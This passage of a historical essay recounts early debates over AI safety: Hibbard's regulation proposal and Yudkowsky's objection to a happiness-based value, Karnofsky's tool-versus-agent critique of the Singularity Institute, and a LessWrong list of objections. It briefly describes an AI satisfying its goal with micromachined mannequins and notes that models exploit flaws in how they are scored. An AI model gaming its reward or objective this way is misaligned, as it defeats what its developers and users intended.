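| Giving an AI any values you like is easy | He never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can inspect a design and tell if it is safe | It won't be simple, but people expect governments to do this for nuclear power |
| Some choices about an AI's values are worth voting on | Yes, such as whether to build AIs for profit or for military victory |

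Most of the disagreements between Hibbard and Yudkowsky depended on how quickly they expected the Singularity to follow the first intelligent machines. It took them seventeen days of argument to discover this, and Hibbard could not have learned it from an FAQ. Two weeks in, Ben Goertzel, the founder of Webmind, suggested that the real division was between people who expected a hard takeoff and people who expected a slow one. Hibbard then explained that he thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that the Singularity would come years or even decades after them, which would give governments time to act. Yudkowsky had guessed Hibbard's view fairly well, though Hibbard resented the guess.

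### "Name one specific regulation"

Yudkowsky then asked Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Yudkowsky said every supporter of AI regulation had so far failed this challenge.

Hibbard posted a draft plan three days later. It applied to any machine that could learn and could perform at least 10¹⁵ operations a second. Such a machine could start with only one value, human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. In the strict version, only a government project could build one, though ordinary uses could get exemptions. Powerful chips would contain a control that stopped them from working together in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Treaties would set up international inspectors, like those for nuclear technology. Hibbard admitted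 that he had no experience of regulation and that professionals would have to improve the plan.

Yudkowsky attacked the happiness rule the same day. He wrote that an AI could satisfy it with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The rule would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people with something that scored better.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were still arguing about this in 2006, when Yudkowsky criticised an earlier version of the idea in a book chapter. Yudkowsky said that many researchers made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published the comment he quoted. Hibbard objected that a few examples did not demonstrate a general problem. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky later quoted Hibbard's main defence, that a superintelligence would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures of smiley faces.

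Hibbard was right that recognizing happiness would not be the obstacle, since today's AI models can easily tell a smiley face from a happy person. But a model that can tell them apart can still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Yudkowsky was right that this problem was general, and developers keep finding models that exploit flaws in how they are scored.

The other half of Hibbard's draft has held up much better, although his threshold is out of date because a single AI chip can now perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The European Union's AI law uses a computing threshold, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips. In his 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky himself asked governments to limit the computing power used for training and to track every AI chip sold. Hibbard had answered a supposedly unanswerable challenge by proposing something similar twenty years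 earlier.

He wrote that what stood out about the institute was its "contempt for the democratic process", which reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Who should do the reading?

The proponents had a fair case for their methods. Critics in any field should find out what the other side has already said, and Yudkowsky drew up the FAQ from questions he had often heard on mailing lists. Most people who asked those questions would have learned more from the FAQ than from a hurried email. In his rules for the Singularitarian list, he asked members to spend a few minutes polishing each post because that saved time for everyone who read it.

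A physics textbook contains results that many people have checked, but critics of Friendly AI had to read several hundred pages by Yudkowsky alone, and he kept changing his mind. In June 2006 he offered his new chapter as "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", so anyone who had worked through the 2001 document now had a different text to read. Critics also had to read nearly everything to discover that an objection had not been answered, as with Hibbard's undefined terms.

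The harm from dismissing critics became clearer in 2012, when Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He had thought from the start that its argument skipped important steps, but for a long time he assumed the fault could easily be his own, because he understood the subject less well. After many discussions he decided otherwise. Supporters had dismissed his objections as "layman's misunderstandings", but he could find nothing the institute had published that answered them clearly.

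Karnofsky objected that even a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute had a formal argument for the AI's safety, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he would put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before the world's fate depended on it. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts prove that a system is secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of "secure".

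Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides what to do. An "agent" would make the same calculation and then act on it. He expected that programmers could build even a very intelligent AI as a tool, since nearly all existing software worked that way. He read the papers people recommended and found that they assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

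An expert could have made the same error. Companies did first sell language models mainly as tools that answered questions, and later turned the same models into agents, largely because customers wanted the work done for them. Somebody at the institute could have predicted this change in a page or two, which would have given Karnofsky a claim to dispute.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently taken over the institute, read a draft of the post and said he generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the point about tools in the second group. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour, and both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky published responses within a few months. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky went on to run, later gave the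 institute millions of dollars.

### A catalogue of objections

Proponents also collected their critics' objections. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page on the forum LessWrong that existed by March 2012, lists thirteen objections, each with at least one example and a short reply. It improved on the 2001 FAQ by quoting named critics.

It was still uneven. Seven of the thirteen objections are illustrated only with remarks from one magazine feature, in which well-known people in technology gave brief opinions. One of them compared a technological singularity to extraterrestrial life, saying that "if it were there, we would have seen it by now", and the whole reply to this is "Not true."

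Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, made the better objection that intelligence comes largely from training and experience, which take time, so machines could not become extremely intelligent quickly. The reply is that intelligence does not necessarily need experience of the outside world, and that billions of copies of a machine could pool what they learned. Hawkins was right that training is important, but the point about copies was also good, and similar to the one Linksvayer had made after the Stanford symposium.

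The page also gives Robin Hanson's objection that no small set of insights would improve every part of a mind at once. It replies that an AI could instead make dozens or thousands of separate improvements relatively quickly. This addresses the objection but not Hanson's other doubt, about whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. The page answers the demand for evidence by conceding that there was not yet enough.

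Readers noticed the weaknesses. One suggested the title should have been "Criticisms of Criticisms of intelligence explosion". Another boasted that his own objections were better than the technology leaders', and someone replied that this was not such a bold claim.

In the comments, one reader complained that a forecast covering several decades with no clear milestones was "equivalent to a wild guess". Another responded with a list of milestones that sceptics and believers could both watch for, including programs that fix bugs automatically, chatbots that win at Turing tests, and an AI that learns chess without anyone explaining the rules. All three have since happened. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned chess without being given the rules.

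LessWrong still directs newcomers to background reading. In *lw team is adjusting moderation policy*, the site's moderators say they hold first posts about AI to a higher standard because there are so many, and they recommend an FAQ. But they also recommend Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster together with Paul Christiano's response, so newcomers now start by reading two experts who disagree.
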